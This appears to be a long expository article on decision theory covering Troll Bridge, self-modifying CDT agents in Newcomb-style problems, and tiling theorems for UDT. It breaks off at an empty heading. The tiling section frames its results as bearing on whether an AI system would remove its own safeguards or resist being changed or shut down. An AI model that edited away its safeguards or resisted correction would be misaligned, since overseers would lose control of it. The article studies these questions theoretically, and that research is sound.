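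Eisenstat meant Troll Bridge to refute a conjecture by Garrabrant that would have used provability to pick out the genuine counterfactuals. Roughly, if PA proves "if A, then B" and does not prove "if A, then not B", then B is what would happen if A were true. By that test, the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. A natural fallback is to trust whichever statement has the shorter proof, but Eisenstat also has a counterexample to this, in which the agent can only search for proofs up to a certain length. The agent fails to find a proof that crossing is good, and PA can prove by running the agent's program that it doesn't cross. From this, PA can prove that if the agent crosses, the result is good, or anything else. That proof must be longer than the limit, while the proof that crossing is bad stays very short. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a more refined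 measure based on proof length and reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### An agent that could weigh the risk

Demski shows that an agent that maximises conditional expectation refuses to cross even if it thinks there is only a one in a million chance that its logic will fail. Such an agent doesn't need a proof that crossing is safe, and at those odds crossing should be worth about 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10, or 9.99998.

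The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. Conditional expectations are undefined for actions of probability zero, so the agent needs a chicken rule, under which it crosses if P(cross) = 0 and stays put if P(don't cross) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays put if the expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

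Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed because crossing had the higher conditional expectation, since the proof makes that expectation −10 and staying is worth 0. It must have crossed because P(cross) was zero, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent's scores are therefore

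V(cross) = −10

V(don't cross) = 0

and it stays where it is. The probability it gives to a failure of its logic has dropped out. If the troll's punishment cost only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still give up the 10, because it is certain of the punishment.

One commenter objected that the proof depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does in a tie. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to match. If the agent crosses when the scores tie, the troll also punishes crossings that result from a tie, and the argument still works. Replacing the chicken rule with random exploration doesn't help either, if the troll punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that has proved crossing is bad would cross only as an experiment or because its logic failed. The troll punishes both, so if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, it really is bad.

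Demski adds, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor that explores may cross successfully for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that a logical inductor whose probabilities jump to 1 as soon as it proves something probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard version appears vulnerable too, because once PA has proved a statement, a trader in the inductor's betting market can buy unlimited shares in that statement without risk of loss and overwhelm everyone who bets the other way. A proof about the agent's action can thus bring about what it proves, as Löb's theorem requires.

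*Passing Troll Bridge* also constructs a market that seems to avoid this. It limits how many shares a trader can move at once and adds a rich "enforcer", a trader whose only job is to make the agent cross. In this version a successful crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. The enforcer keeps buying shares in a successful crossing, which holds their price at 50.5 cents or more, so the agent keeps crossing. The construction's inventor calls it "horribly hacky", and it relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls and on the proofs arriving in an unbiased order.

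### Whether the agent is being foolish

A commenter gave a sensible-sounding version of the first argument. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that its logic is consistent, so its logic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agrees that this isn't obviously crazy for an agent that acts only on proofs. He thinks it is crazy for an agent that can weigh risks, which he compares to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player rejects the winning move because only weak players put their queens in danger, and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. The player should judge the move by what it leads to before taking it as a sign of weakness.

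Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, in which a harmless act is a sign of a hidden defect. Demski, who is generally dissatisfied with how the smoking lesion is set up, has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Eells's defence of EDT doesn't work for Troll Bridge, because the agent has no equivalent of a craving to notice and can't check beforehand that its logic is consistent.

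*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair. Almost every learning algorithm has some way of trying actions that look inferior, and one can always invent a troll that punishes doing so. An agent that can't run experiments can't be expected to learn what causes what, so its failure at the bridge is weak evidence against its decision rule.

Demski accepts this for agents that learn only by trial and reward. But if such an agent starts out expecting the crossing to go well, it will cross, succeed, and keep crossing, so its failure depends on its starting beliefs. The logical agent refuses whatever its starting beliefs are. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he also requires a real Troll Bridge to give the agent a way out. If the troll also punished any crossing not backed by a record of earlier successes, every learner would fail, but refusing would not be foolish, because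 no agent could ever build up the record it needed to cross. In the original problem, the agent could cross unharmed.

### Blocking the proof

The chicken rule prevents the spurious proofs of Five-and-Ten, but it also gives the troll something to punish. Making the agent's probabilities follow its proofs less closely can happen to block the argument at the bridge. Demski finds this unprincipled, because respecting logic more strictly normally protects an agent from losing bets, and he sees no independent reason for an exception here.

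Another possible solution is to score actions by counterfactuals that don't have to follow the agent's proofs. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for this, but an agent whose counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations is vulnerable to Demski's Dutch book. Demski proposes that the two agree in fact, but that the agent doesn't calculate one from the other, so they can still differ inside a hypothetical argument.

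Suppose an agent scores actions by counterfactual expectation, and its counterfactual and conditional expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument begins by assuming that crossing provably yields −10. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent would then still cross, because crossing has the higher score. That is a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get +10.

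The blocked step goes from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross, unless for a bad reason". Without it, the argument can't show that if crossing is provably bad, then it is bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Because the agent never proves that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation of crossing can also stay at +10. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical situation that never arises, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

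The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that the troll would then punish every agent that doesn't decide as an EDT agent does, and since an EDT agent doesn't cross, no agent could cross safely. The problem would then fail his test that the agent must have a way out.

In this example Demski stipulates that the expectations agree. As of 2021, he had not constructed a rule that would make them agree through experience while still allowing counterfactuals that aren't constrained by a proof that crossing is bad. Permissive theories allow such counterfactuals but don't ensure that the expectations agree, and the restrictive theory he wants is still only a list of requirements.

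One candidate is a new kind of conditional bet that would pay according to what happens if the agent crosses and refund the stake if it does not. Logical induction already allows ordinary conditional bets, but their prices follow the ratio P(cross and +10) / P(cross). If PA proves that crossing pays −10, the numerator becomes zero and the bet on +10 is worthless, so the Löbian argument works again. The new bets would have to keep their value despite such a proof, as long as actual crossings kept going well. Demski acknowledges that this means rejecting the ratio formula even where P(cross) is above zero and the formula is well defined, which goes further than most philosophers who have questioned it.

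## Newcomb's problem for an agent that can rewrite itself

Benson-Tilsen doubted that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the chicken rule. A CDT agent with that ability would also abandon CDT if it expected to meet Newcomb's predictor and could make the change before the predictor examined it.

Suppose a program that follows CDT can edit itself at 7 a.m. The predictor scans its code at 8, fills the boxes and leaves, and the program chooses at 9. She is right 99% of the time. At 7 the scan is still to come, so the edit affects what she will find, and the causal expectations are

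U(edit to one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

U(keep CDT) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

CDT therefore recommends giving up CDT for any price below $979,000. The figures match EDT's scores for one-boxing and two-boxing because here the agent's action causally influences the prediction. If the predictor had scanned the code at 6, an edit at 7 would come too late to affect the boxes. Keeping CDT would then look $1,000 better, as two-boxing does in the standard problem.

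### What the agent turns into

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined a CDT agent who might meet such problems without warning and resolves to act in all of them as an ideal one-boxer would. He concluded that by doing so she turns herself completely into an ideal one-boxer. Later accounts reach a narrower conclusion.

At 7 the program can compare two new rules. One is to always take one box, and the other is to take one box unless the predictor's information dates from before 7, in which case the program takes both. The rules differ only against a predictor who scanned early, and by causal reasoning nothing the program does at 7 can change what she put in the boxes. The rule with the exception therefore looks $1,000 better, and the program adopts it. The Arbital article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the result "Son-of-CDT".

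| Predictor's information | CDT | EDT | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before the edit | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| From after the edit | Both boxes | One box | One box |

The successor follows neither standard theory. Its choice depends on whether the predictor got her information before or after the edit, even if she makes the prediction much later. A good predictor who scanned the code at 6 can foresee the edit, including the exception, so she usually leaves the opaque box empty. The successor averages $11,000 against her and $990,000 against a predictor who scanned at 8, although the payoffs and the accuracy are the same. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further programs that the successor writes will keep the time of the original edit as the cutoff.

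Soares and Fallenstein show the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. A CDT program can edit itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can edit themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 the program would make itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it will not make the change at time 3, even though its preferences are the same. By then it treats the copy's decision as independent of its own, although the two will reason identically.

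The exception leaves the program vulnerable to anyone who has its original code. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has stolen the code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. Before he decides, the program may edit itself to refuse. If it were going to make this edit, he could predict that from the stolen code and would leave the program alone. But the program treats his prediction as something it can't influence. If it is sure that he expects payment, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it declines the edit and would even pay $49 million to prevent it. CDT never recommends this edit, however early the program considers it, because the original code is always in the program's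 past.

### From replacing the rule to rejecting it

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if agents who use it wish they had a different one. The argument against CDT is that a good rule should not give its users reason to abandon it, and CDT does. Arbital gives an example in which this inconsistency costs the agent money. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's predictor pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the boxes are filled, she gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and she pays again. If the predictor foresaw all this, she goes home with $800.

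Requiring a rule to recommend itself is too strong as a general principle, though, and Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem is a counterexample. In it, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. A parent who could rewrite herself to choose that way for an hour would do it, but that doesn't make it a mistake to consider consequences in general. It also proves little when a rule does recommend itself. An agent that valued clear thinking above any sum of money could keep CDT and never regret it. Arbital points out that "alphabetical decision theory" also recommends itself, since it comes before "causal decision theory" in the alphabet.

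EDT fails the test too. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda, a clinical trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Subjects who got the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of those who pick either flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, the conditional expectations are

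V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

so an EDT agent eats chocolate. Before the trial, a binding decision about the ice cream says nothing about which soda the agent will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the same agent would edit itself to eat vanilla.

In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), Demski tried to turn the test into a definition by proposing that the right counterfactuals are the ones an agent would edit itself to use if it lacked them. His example is a gambler who bets on a distant digit of π with a partner who can't enforce payment, and who therefore offers a bet only if he expects her to pay when she loses. If a proof that she has lost would make her ignore the case in which she won, she won't pay, so she never gets the favourable bet.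 She therefore has reason to adopt a rule that still gives weight to that case. A CDT agent's edit, however, would cover only predictions based on information gathered after the edit, so the counterfactuals the test selects depend on the rule the agent starts with.

### What causalists say

Causalists accept the calculation at 7 a.m. but deny that it shows anything about the choice at 9. They say that editing a rule and taking a box are separate acts, and that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the example of a man with a secret. People would be unlikely to blackmail him if they knew he would accept ruin rather than pay. But once someone has threatened him and wants a single payment of $1, Schwarz thinks he would be insane to refuse, assuming the choice will never come up again. An engineer who wants an agent to prosper over its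 lifetime might build one that refuses, but that doesn't settle what the man should do once he has been threatened.

Schwarz adds that the engineer could keep CDT and give the agent enough pride that it would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail. Blackmailers would avoid this agent too. This weakens the argument that CDT is the wrong rule because agents who refuse do better, at least for blackmail. Schwarz grants that the proud agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise.

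James Joyce makes a related point in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but she envies Irene's options rather than her choice, because Irene had a million dollars within reach and Rachel never did. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards a disposition that the agent already had, and the choice itself can only add or forgo $1,000. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel's decision settles which type she is. In his view, her type is fixed only in the sense that she won't decide differently, and the same is true of any act she could have performed but won't.

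The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), also held that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He then asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded that they need not. By conditional expectation, one-boxing is better exactly when

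P(million | one box) > P(million | two boxes) + 0.001

Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is a nearly certain sign of the million and the inequality holds, so EDT counts one-boxing as rational. If it is two-boxing, the million goes with two-boxing, so EDT counts two-boxing as rational. If the two choices tie, she never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Every case is contradictory, so no predictor can openly reward what EDT calls irrational. Some of Lewis's listeners suggested that the proof would not apply to an EDT agent already certain to take both boxes, because the probability on the left is then undefined. He replied that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain.

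It is therefore consistent for two-boxers to say that one-boxers' money rewards irrationality and for one-boxers to deny it. Lewis regretfully called this a standoff. Bales (2018) agrees in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from wealth does not decide the matter. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer answer that the sign of rationality is how much wealth agents create in the long run rather than how much they end up with. By that measure Rachel does better than Irene, since she adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left.

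### When a problem is fair

Both sides agree that the Alphabetical Box tells us nothing about which rule is rational, so they need a way to decide whether Newcomb's problem is like it. Yudkowsky's test looks at how a problem computes its payoffs. In an "action-determined" problem, they depend on the agent only through acts it has already performed. CDT agents do as well as anyone there and have no reason to edit themselves. In a "decision-determined" problem, the payoffs may also depend on which choice the agent is going to make, but never on how it arrives at that choice. He counts all these problems as fair, including Newcomb's. (Nozick's original version fails the test, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for people she expects to toss a coin.)

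A record of people's choices and payoffs is not enough to show that a problem is fair. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took the first was ill for a week, and everyone who took the second was ill for a month. But only people with a particular gene took the second, which would have made everyone else ill for just a day. In the record, each choice always has the same payoff, even though the payoffs also depend on genes.

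A causalist can object that paying people for choices they haven't made yet is artificial. Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a selfish driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost the driver $20. The man promises to pay $100 when they reach town, but he can't lie convincingly, so if he is someone who won't pay once he is safe, the driver leaves him there. The driver is only trying to make a profit, not to punish a theory of rationality. According to Arbital, EDT doesn't help the man, because once he is in town, refusing to pay is no longer evidence that the driver will abandon him. Both a CDT agent and an EDT agent would want to rewrite themselves before meeting the driver.

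The definition still handles some cases poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on actions, but an FDT agent always loses while others may win. They consider this unfair and admit that they have no general way to translate such a game into an equivalent one for another theory. In a case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. CDT agents in his position live much happier lives.

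### A game in which EDT ends up poorer

The taunt "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" works only if one theory reliably makes its followers richer. Weatherson tests this with a game between a chooser and a demon. The chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". The demon hears this and tries to guess how the coin landed. Before the toss, it has already predicted, almost without error, what she would say in each case. Her payoffs are:

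| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory says "up". After tails, the result depends on the prediction. If the demon expected "up" either way, hearing it tells the demon nothing, so it guesses by tossing its own coin. It does the same if she surprises it with "down". If it expected "down" after tails, it takes "up" to mean heads and "down" to mean tails. Her expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

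| | Demon expected "up" | Demon expected "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "down" | 22 | 44 |

EDT compares the diagonal entries, 34 and 44, and recommends "down". The demon then always guesses correctly, so an EDT agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT is the rule used to measure how badly each city failed in Death in Damascus. Here it gives "up" a margin of 34 − 22 = 12 and "down" a margin of 44 − 40 = 4. Agents who follow it always say "up", so the demon learns nothing and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

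Not every causal theory does this well. Both choices are ratifiable after tails, and causalists disagree about how to choose between ratifiable options. Arntzenius's version gives the same answer as EDT here, Spencer's permits either word, and Joyce's gives an answer that depends on what the chooser initially expects to say.

Ian Wells earlier described a two-step game in which EDT agents pay to restrict their own later choice and end up poorer than CDT agents. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unequal, since the two kinds of agent begin with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the EDT agent expects a full box and the CDT agent an empty one. His own game also avoids the objection, because when the coin lands tails, all choosers know that they would have said "up" after heads and that the demon foresaw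 it.

He then replaces the 400 with a variable x. Each theory's advice stays the same for any positive x. EDT agents still average 42, while followers of Gallow's rule average (108 + x)/4, so EDT agents are richer if x is below 60 and poorer if it is above. The theories' advice differs only on what to say after tails, yet x, which is paid only after heads, determines which agents are richer. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use wealth as their argument against CDT.

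An evidentialist might call the game unfair. Yudkowsky's definition of fairness supports this, because it allows payoffs to depend only on decisions the agent actually faces, and here the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. The game is fair under Arbital's wider definition, which allows payoffs to depend on the agent's behaviour in any situation.

On the wider definition, the argument from wealth favours rules that evaluate a whole plan in advance. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the plan that looks best before it has observed anything. When x is 400, it plans to choose "up" whatever the coin shows, and it averages 127. When x is 50, that plan would average only 39.5, so the agent plans to choose "down" after tails and averages 42. An EDT agent that could edit itself before the toss would choose the same plans. Weatherson leaves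 open whether defenders of such theories may appeal to wealth, but he thinks they face separate difficulties when a usually reliable predictor has plainly made a mistake. Schwarz's blackmailer could make such a mistake by threatening a man who was always going to refuse. Under a rule that evaluates plans in advance, that man should still accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

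## When an agent keeps its own decision rule: the tiling theorems

An agent that settles its whole plan before observing anything should have no reason to bind its later self, since the later self already follows that plan. This was part of UDT's appeal when Wei Dai introduced the theory in 2009. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give what they believe are the first proofs of this and state the assumptions behind each. Those assumptions also make it possible to find the step where the same proof fails for CDT.

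A decision rule tiles when an agent that follows it does not prefer that its later self follow a different one. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a plane. Demski and colleagues ask whether an AI system would keep its safeguards if it could remove them. They apply the same idea to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to AI systems that ought to let people change them or shut them down.

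Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. It would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this. Stuart Armstrong pointed out the same year that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove a tiling result.

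### Trust between earlier and later selves

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and observations include the agent's memories. Self-modifying actions change how the policy responds to other observations. Demski and colleagues pair each of these actions with a look-alike that changes nothing. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the look-alike is pretending to do so convincingly enough to fool any onlooker.

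To find a policy's effective policy, one replaces each edit with its look-alike and writes the edit's results directly into the policy. For example, the program that can edit itself at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's boxes at 9 might have the policy of turning itself into a one-boxer at 7 and taking both boxes at 9. The edit overrides the second part, so the effective policy, which looks the same from outside, is to pretend to edit at 7 and take one box at 9.

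An earlier self trusts a later self if there is no available modification that it would prefer to make. It may still expect the later self to do badly, as long as no available modification would do better.

### Counterfactual mugging

Demski and colleagues work with UDT because EDT does not tile either. Their example is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov devised in 2009. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100 if she predicts it would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

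Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45

and a commitment to refuse is worth 0. An EDT agent would therefore give up to $45 to bind itself to pay. But if it is still free when it sees heads, its conditional expectations are −10 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it refuses. CDT gives the same advice at both times. In the original Newcomb's problem an EDT agent has no wish to bind itself, but here the $100 depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

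UDT keeps using the prior, the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. Let E(o → a) be the expected utility, calculated from the prior, of responding to observation o with action a. Then E(heads → pay) is 45 and E(heads → refuse) is 0, so the UDT agent hands over the $10 even though it sees that the coin landed heads. It doesn't need a commitment to do this.

To someone who has already seen heads, this looks like throwing away $10. One way to reconcile the theories is to say that they answer different questions. EDT and CDT address which action is best now, and UDT addresses which policy would have been best to have. Demski attributes a view like this to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and argues against it in *Coherent Care* (2026). Demski says that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against one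 another. He tentatively allows that an agent may refuse to pay if it cares only about what happens in the world it is actually in.

He also admits that UDT has a drawback. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (including, for CDT, its beliefs about causes), but UDT also needs a prior, which the agent has to get from somewhere. Experience never replaces that prior. If the predictor came back every week with the same offer about the same toss, the calculation would give the same result each time, and a UDT agent would keep paying $10 a week forever.

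### Two short theorems

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 takes the action with the highest E(o → a) for the current observation, while UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and adopts the best.

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it chose, learns that this is its second try, and presses again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. Let r be the probability the agent gives to pressing red on the other try, whatever it does on this one. Its expected earnings in dollars are then 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red whenever r exceeds two-thirds. It can end up with only $5 because red is the better choice on each try if the other press is red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies covering both tries, so it presses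 green twice.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes only policy fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. An environment may penalize an agent for walking east, because the agent could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ or for reaching a choice by editing itself instead of choosing directly. Without an assumption like this, no rule could tile, since an environment could penalize an agent for tiling. With it, the proof takes one line. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no edits and is exactly as good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to edit itself.

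Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent makes one enormous choice at the start and never has to decide whether to trust a later self whose choice is still open. Real agents cannot work out every response in advance, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for tiling results that obey what they called the Vingean principle, under which the earlier self may be unable to predict the later self's actions and has to trust it on more abstract grounds.

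UDT 1.0 fits this better because it chooses each response only when the agent needs it. The second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given policy fairness and a further assumption called policy coordination. Policy coordination requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses, taken alone, also scores at least as well as the agent's own response to the same observation. An agent stuck on red violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press scores worse by itself.

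The proof starts from the supposition that the agent strictly prefers an edit at some observation. By policy fairness, the effective policy is exactly as good as the policy with the edit, so by policy coordination, its response at that observation must score at least as well as the edit. But that response is not an edit, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself here only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

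### The chain of inequalities

In the third theorem, the agent has to reason about how its later self decides. Here x is the observation at which the agent could edit itself, y is the observation at which the edit would take effect, m is the edit, m′ is its look-alike, and f is the response that m installs. An ordinary action is one that is not an edit.

The assumption of limited self-modification keeps the edits simple. Each changes exactly one response, which cannot be the response to x itself, and the response it installs cannot be another edit. The proof then compares the edit with the best ordinary action in six steps:

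1. E(x → m) = E(x → m′, y → f)
2. ≤ the highest E(x → a, y → f), over ordinary actions a
3. ≤ the highest E(x → a, y → b), over ordinary actions a and any responses b
4. ≤ the highest E(x → a, y → the response from the best pair), over ordinary actions a
5. = the highest E(x → a, y → the response that scores best on its own), over ordinary actions a
6. = the highest E(x → a), over ordinary actions a

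Step 1 assumes fine-grained fairness, which means that making the edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it when the policy already contains the response the edit would install. Steps 2 and 3 need no assumption, because the best of several options is at least as good as any one of them.

Step 4 is the assumption called faith in joint argmax. In step 3 the agent considers particular responses by name and finds the best pair. In step 4 it knows its response to y only by description, as whichever one belongs to the best pair. The assumption is that the agent values the response at least as highly under that description as it does by name. A chess player lacks this faith if she rates a certain move at 0.9 when she looks at it, but rates "whatever move I shall judge best" at only 0.7 because she distrusts her own judgment. She would gladly commit to the move now.

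Step 5, action coordination, requires the agent to be certain that the response to y that scores best on its own is also part of the best pair. This rules out the button problem, where red may score best on its own although the best pair is green and green. In step 6, the agent uses its knowledge of its own decision procedure. It is already certain that it will respond to y with whatever scores best, so conditioning on this changes nothing and the condition can be removed.

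In counterfactual mugging, let x be the moment before the toss, y the observation of heads, and m an edit to the agent's code that makes it pay. Making the edit is worth 45. Pretending to make it is also worth 45 if the agent will pay anyway, and no other combination of choices is worth more. A UDT agent knows that after seeing heads it will take the action that scores best by its prior, which is paying, and it values that at 45. It therefore gains nothing by editing its code.

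### Putting causal expectations into the chain

Demski and colleagues say in a single sentence that CDT fails to tile in Newcomb's problem, and do not work the case through. The calculations below are not theirs. They use the chain with causal expectations in place of conditional ones, along with a simpler, one-action form of faith in joint argmax that Demski and colleagues give in an appendix. They call it faith in argmax:

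value of "I take whichever action scores highest" ≥ the highest score

At 7, an hour before the predictor's scan, the self-editing program from the earlier example expects $990,000 from being a one-boxer. But its later self will score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so the earlier self expects $11,000 from the rule "choose whatever my later self scores highest."

| What the earlier self evaluates | UDT, counterfactual mugging | EDT, counterfactual mugging | CDT, Newcomb's problem |
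|---|---|---|---|
| Make the edit | $45 | $45 | $990,000 |
| Pretend to, with the response already in the policy | $45 | $45 | $990,000 |
| Best pair of actions | $45 | $45 | $990,000 |
| Leave the later self to take what it scores highest | $45 | $0 | $11,000 |

The break comes between the last two rows, where the agent needs faith in argmax. The EDT agent loses that faith because its later self will have updated on seeing heads, while the CDT agent loses it even though its later self will have learned nothing about the boxes. At 7 the CDT agent scores a one-boxing program by what the predictor will do when it finds such a program, but at 9 it scores one-boxing by what is already in the box. An EDT agent in this problem uses the same figure of $990,000 at both times and does not change its code.

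A different assumption fails if the terms are read differently. Faith in argmax, as Demski and colleagues write it, uses one set of scores throughout. If both selves' choices are scored as the 7 o'clock self scores them, faith holds, but the agent no longer knows its decision procedure, because its later self will not take the action that scores highest by that measure. Alternatively, the choice at 9 can be treated as set by hand after the scan. One-boxing is then worth only about $10,000 to a known two-boxer, while the edit is still worth $990,000, so fine-grained fairness fails at the first step. In all three readings, an assumption fails because an edit at 7 affects the prediction and a choice at 9 does not.

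If the predictor had scanned the code at 6, there would be no break, because both selves would favour taking both boxes and the earlier self would trust the later one.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer breaks the chain even if both selves use exactly the same scores. Option a₀ pays 1/2, and a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent cannot yet tell which of its scores will come out higher, and let r be its probability that the program will choose a₀. With the program's output held fixed, the causal scores are

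U(a₀) = 1/2

U(a₁) = r

so the highest score is at least 1/2. But whatever the agent takes is what its program chooses. It gets 1/2 if that is a₀ and 0 if it is a₁, so taking whichever action scores highest is worth

r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 0 = r/2

This falls short of the highest score by at least 1/4 at every value of r. When r is 0.6, the highest score is 0.6 but the agent can expect only 0.3. An edit that made it take a₀ would raise that expectation to 0.5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.2 for the edit. Conditional expectations leave no such gap, because V(a₀) is 1/2, V(a₁) is 0, and an agent that takes the action with the higher value receives 1/2.

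Deciding from the prior would not fix CDT here, because no information arrives before the choice. An updateless agent that used causal scores would have the same gap. That gap is also why the buyer in the priced-boxes problem pays on Monday to avoid choosing on Tuesday.

However, a failure of faith need not give the agent a reason to edit itself. In Death in Damascus, each city's final score of 50 overstates the man's 10% chance of survival, so he lacks faith in his own argmax. But an edit that bound him to a city before Death made the forecast would still leave his chance at 10%. The theorem's conditions guarantee that a rule will tile, but a rule that violates them may still tile in a particular problem.

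### Eisenstat's result for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat had earlier obtained a limited tiling result for agents that do not know all the consequences of their beliefs. His agent chooses 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many turns, and its utility is a computable function of the whole sequence of choices. Each turn, a logical inductor estimates the utility of choosing 0 and of choosing 1, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. The traders in the inductor's market can see all past actions.

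Eisenstat proved that in the long run such an agent does not expect to gain by replacing its next few choices with any fixed, efficiently computable sequence of actions. He rescaled the utilities so that later choices do not become negligible, which would make the result trivial. The main assumption, which resembles faith in argmax, is that the agent's estimate for "whatever I do next" approaches its estimate for the particular action it goes on to take, even when something else chose the last few actions.

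The proof relies on unusually good feedback. The utility is an explicit function of the actions, so the agent can calculate the utility an untaken action would have produced. This corrects the agent's false beliefs in Five-and-Ten, and the agent also learns to cross in Troll Bridge. But such a function cannot account for a prediction that varies with the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would recalculate its past rounds, find that taking the second box always adds $1,000, and learn to take both.

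An environment that simulates the agent and punishes whatever it is about to do violates the main assumption. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I do next" but about 1/2 from each action when it considers that action by name. The Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same kind of gap, and in both cases the gap gives the agent a reason to change itself.

The result also covers only a fixed number of steps, because the proof builds trust one step at a time. A swimmer might believe that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, yet stay ashore because each stroke carries a small chance that she will give up, and those chances add up over a long distance. The replacement sequence also cannot depend on the inductor's own future prices, so Eisenstat's agent can compare itself with a fixed list of actions but not with another agent as sophisticated as itself.

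### What the third theorem asks of an agent

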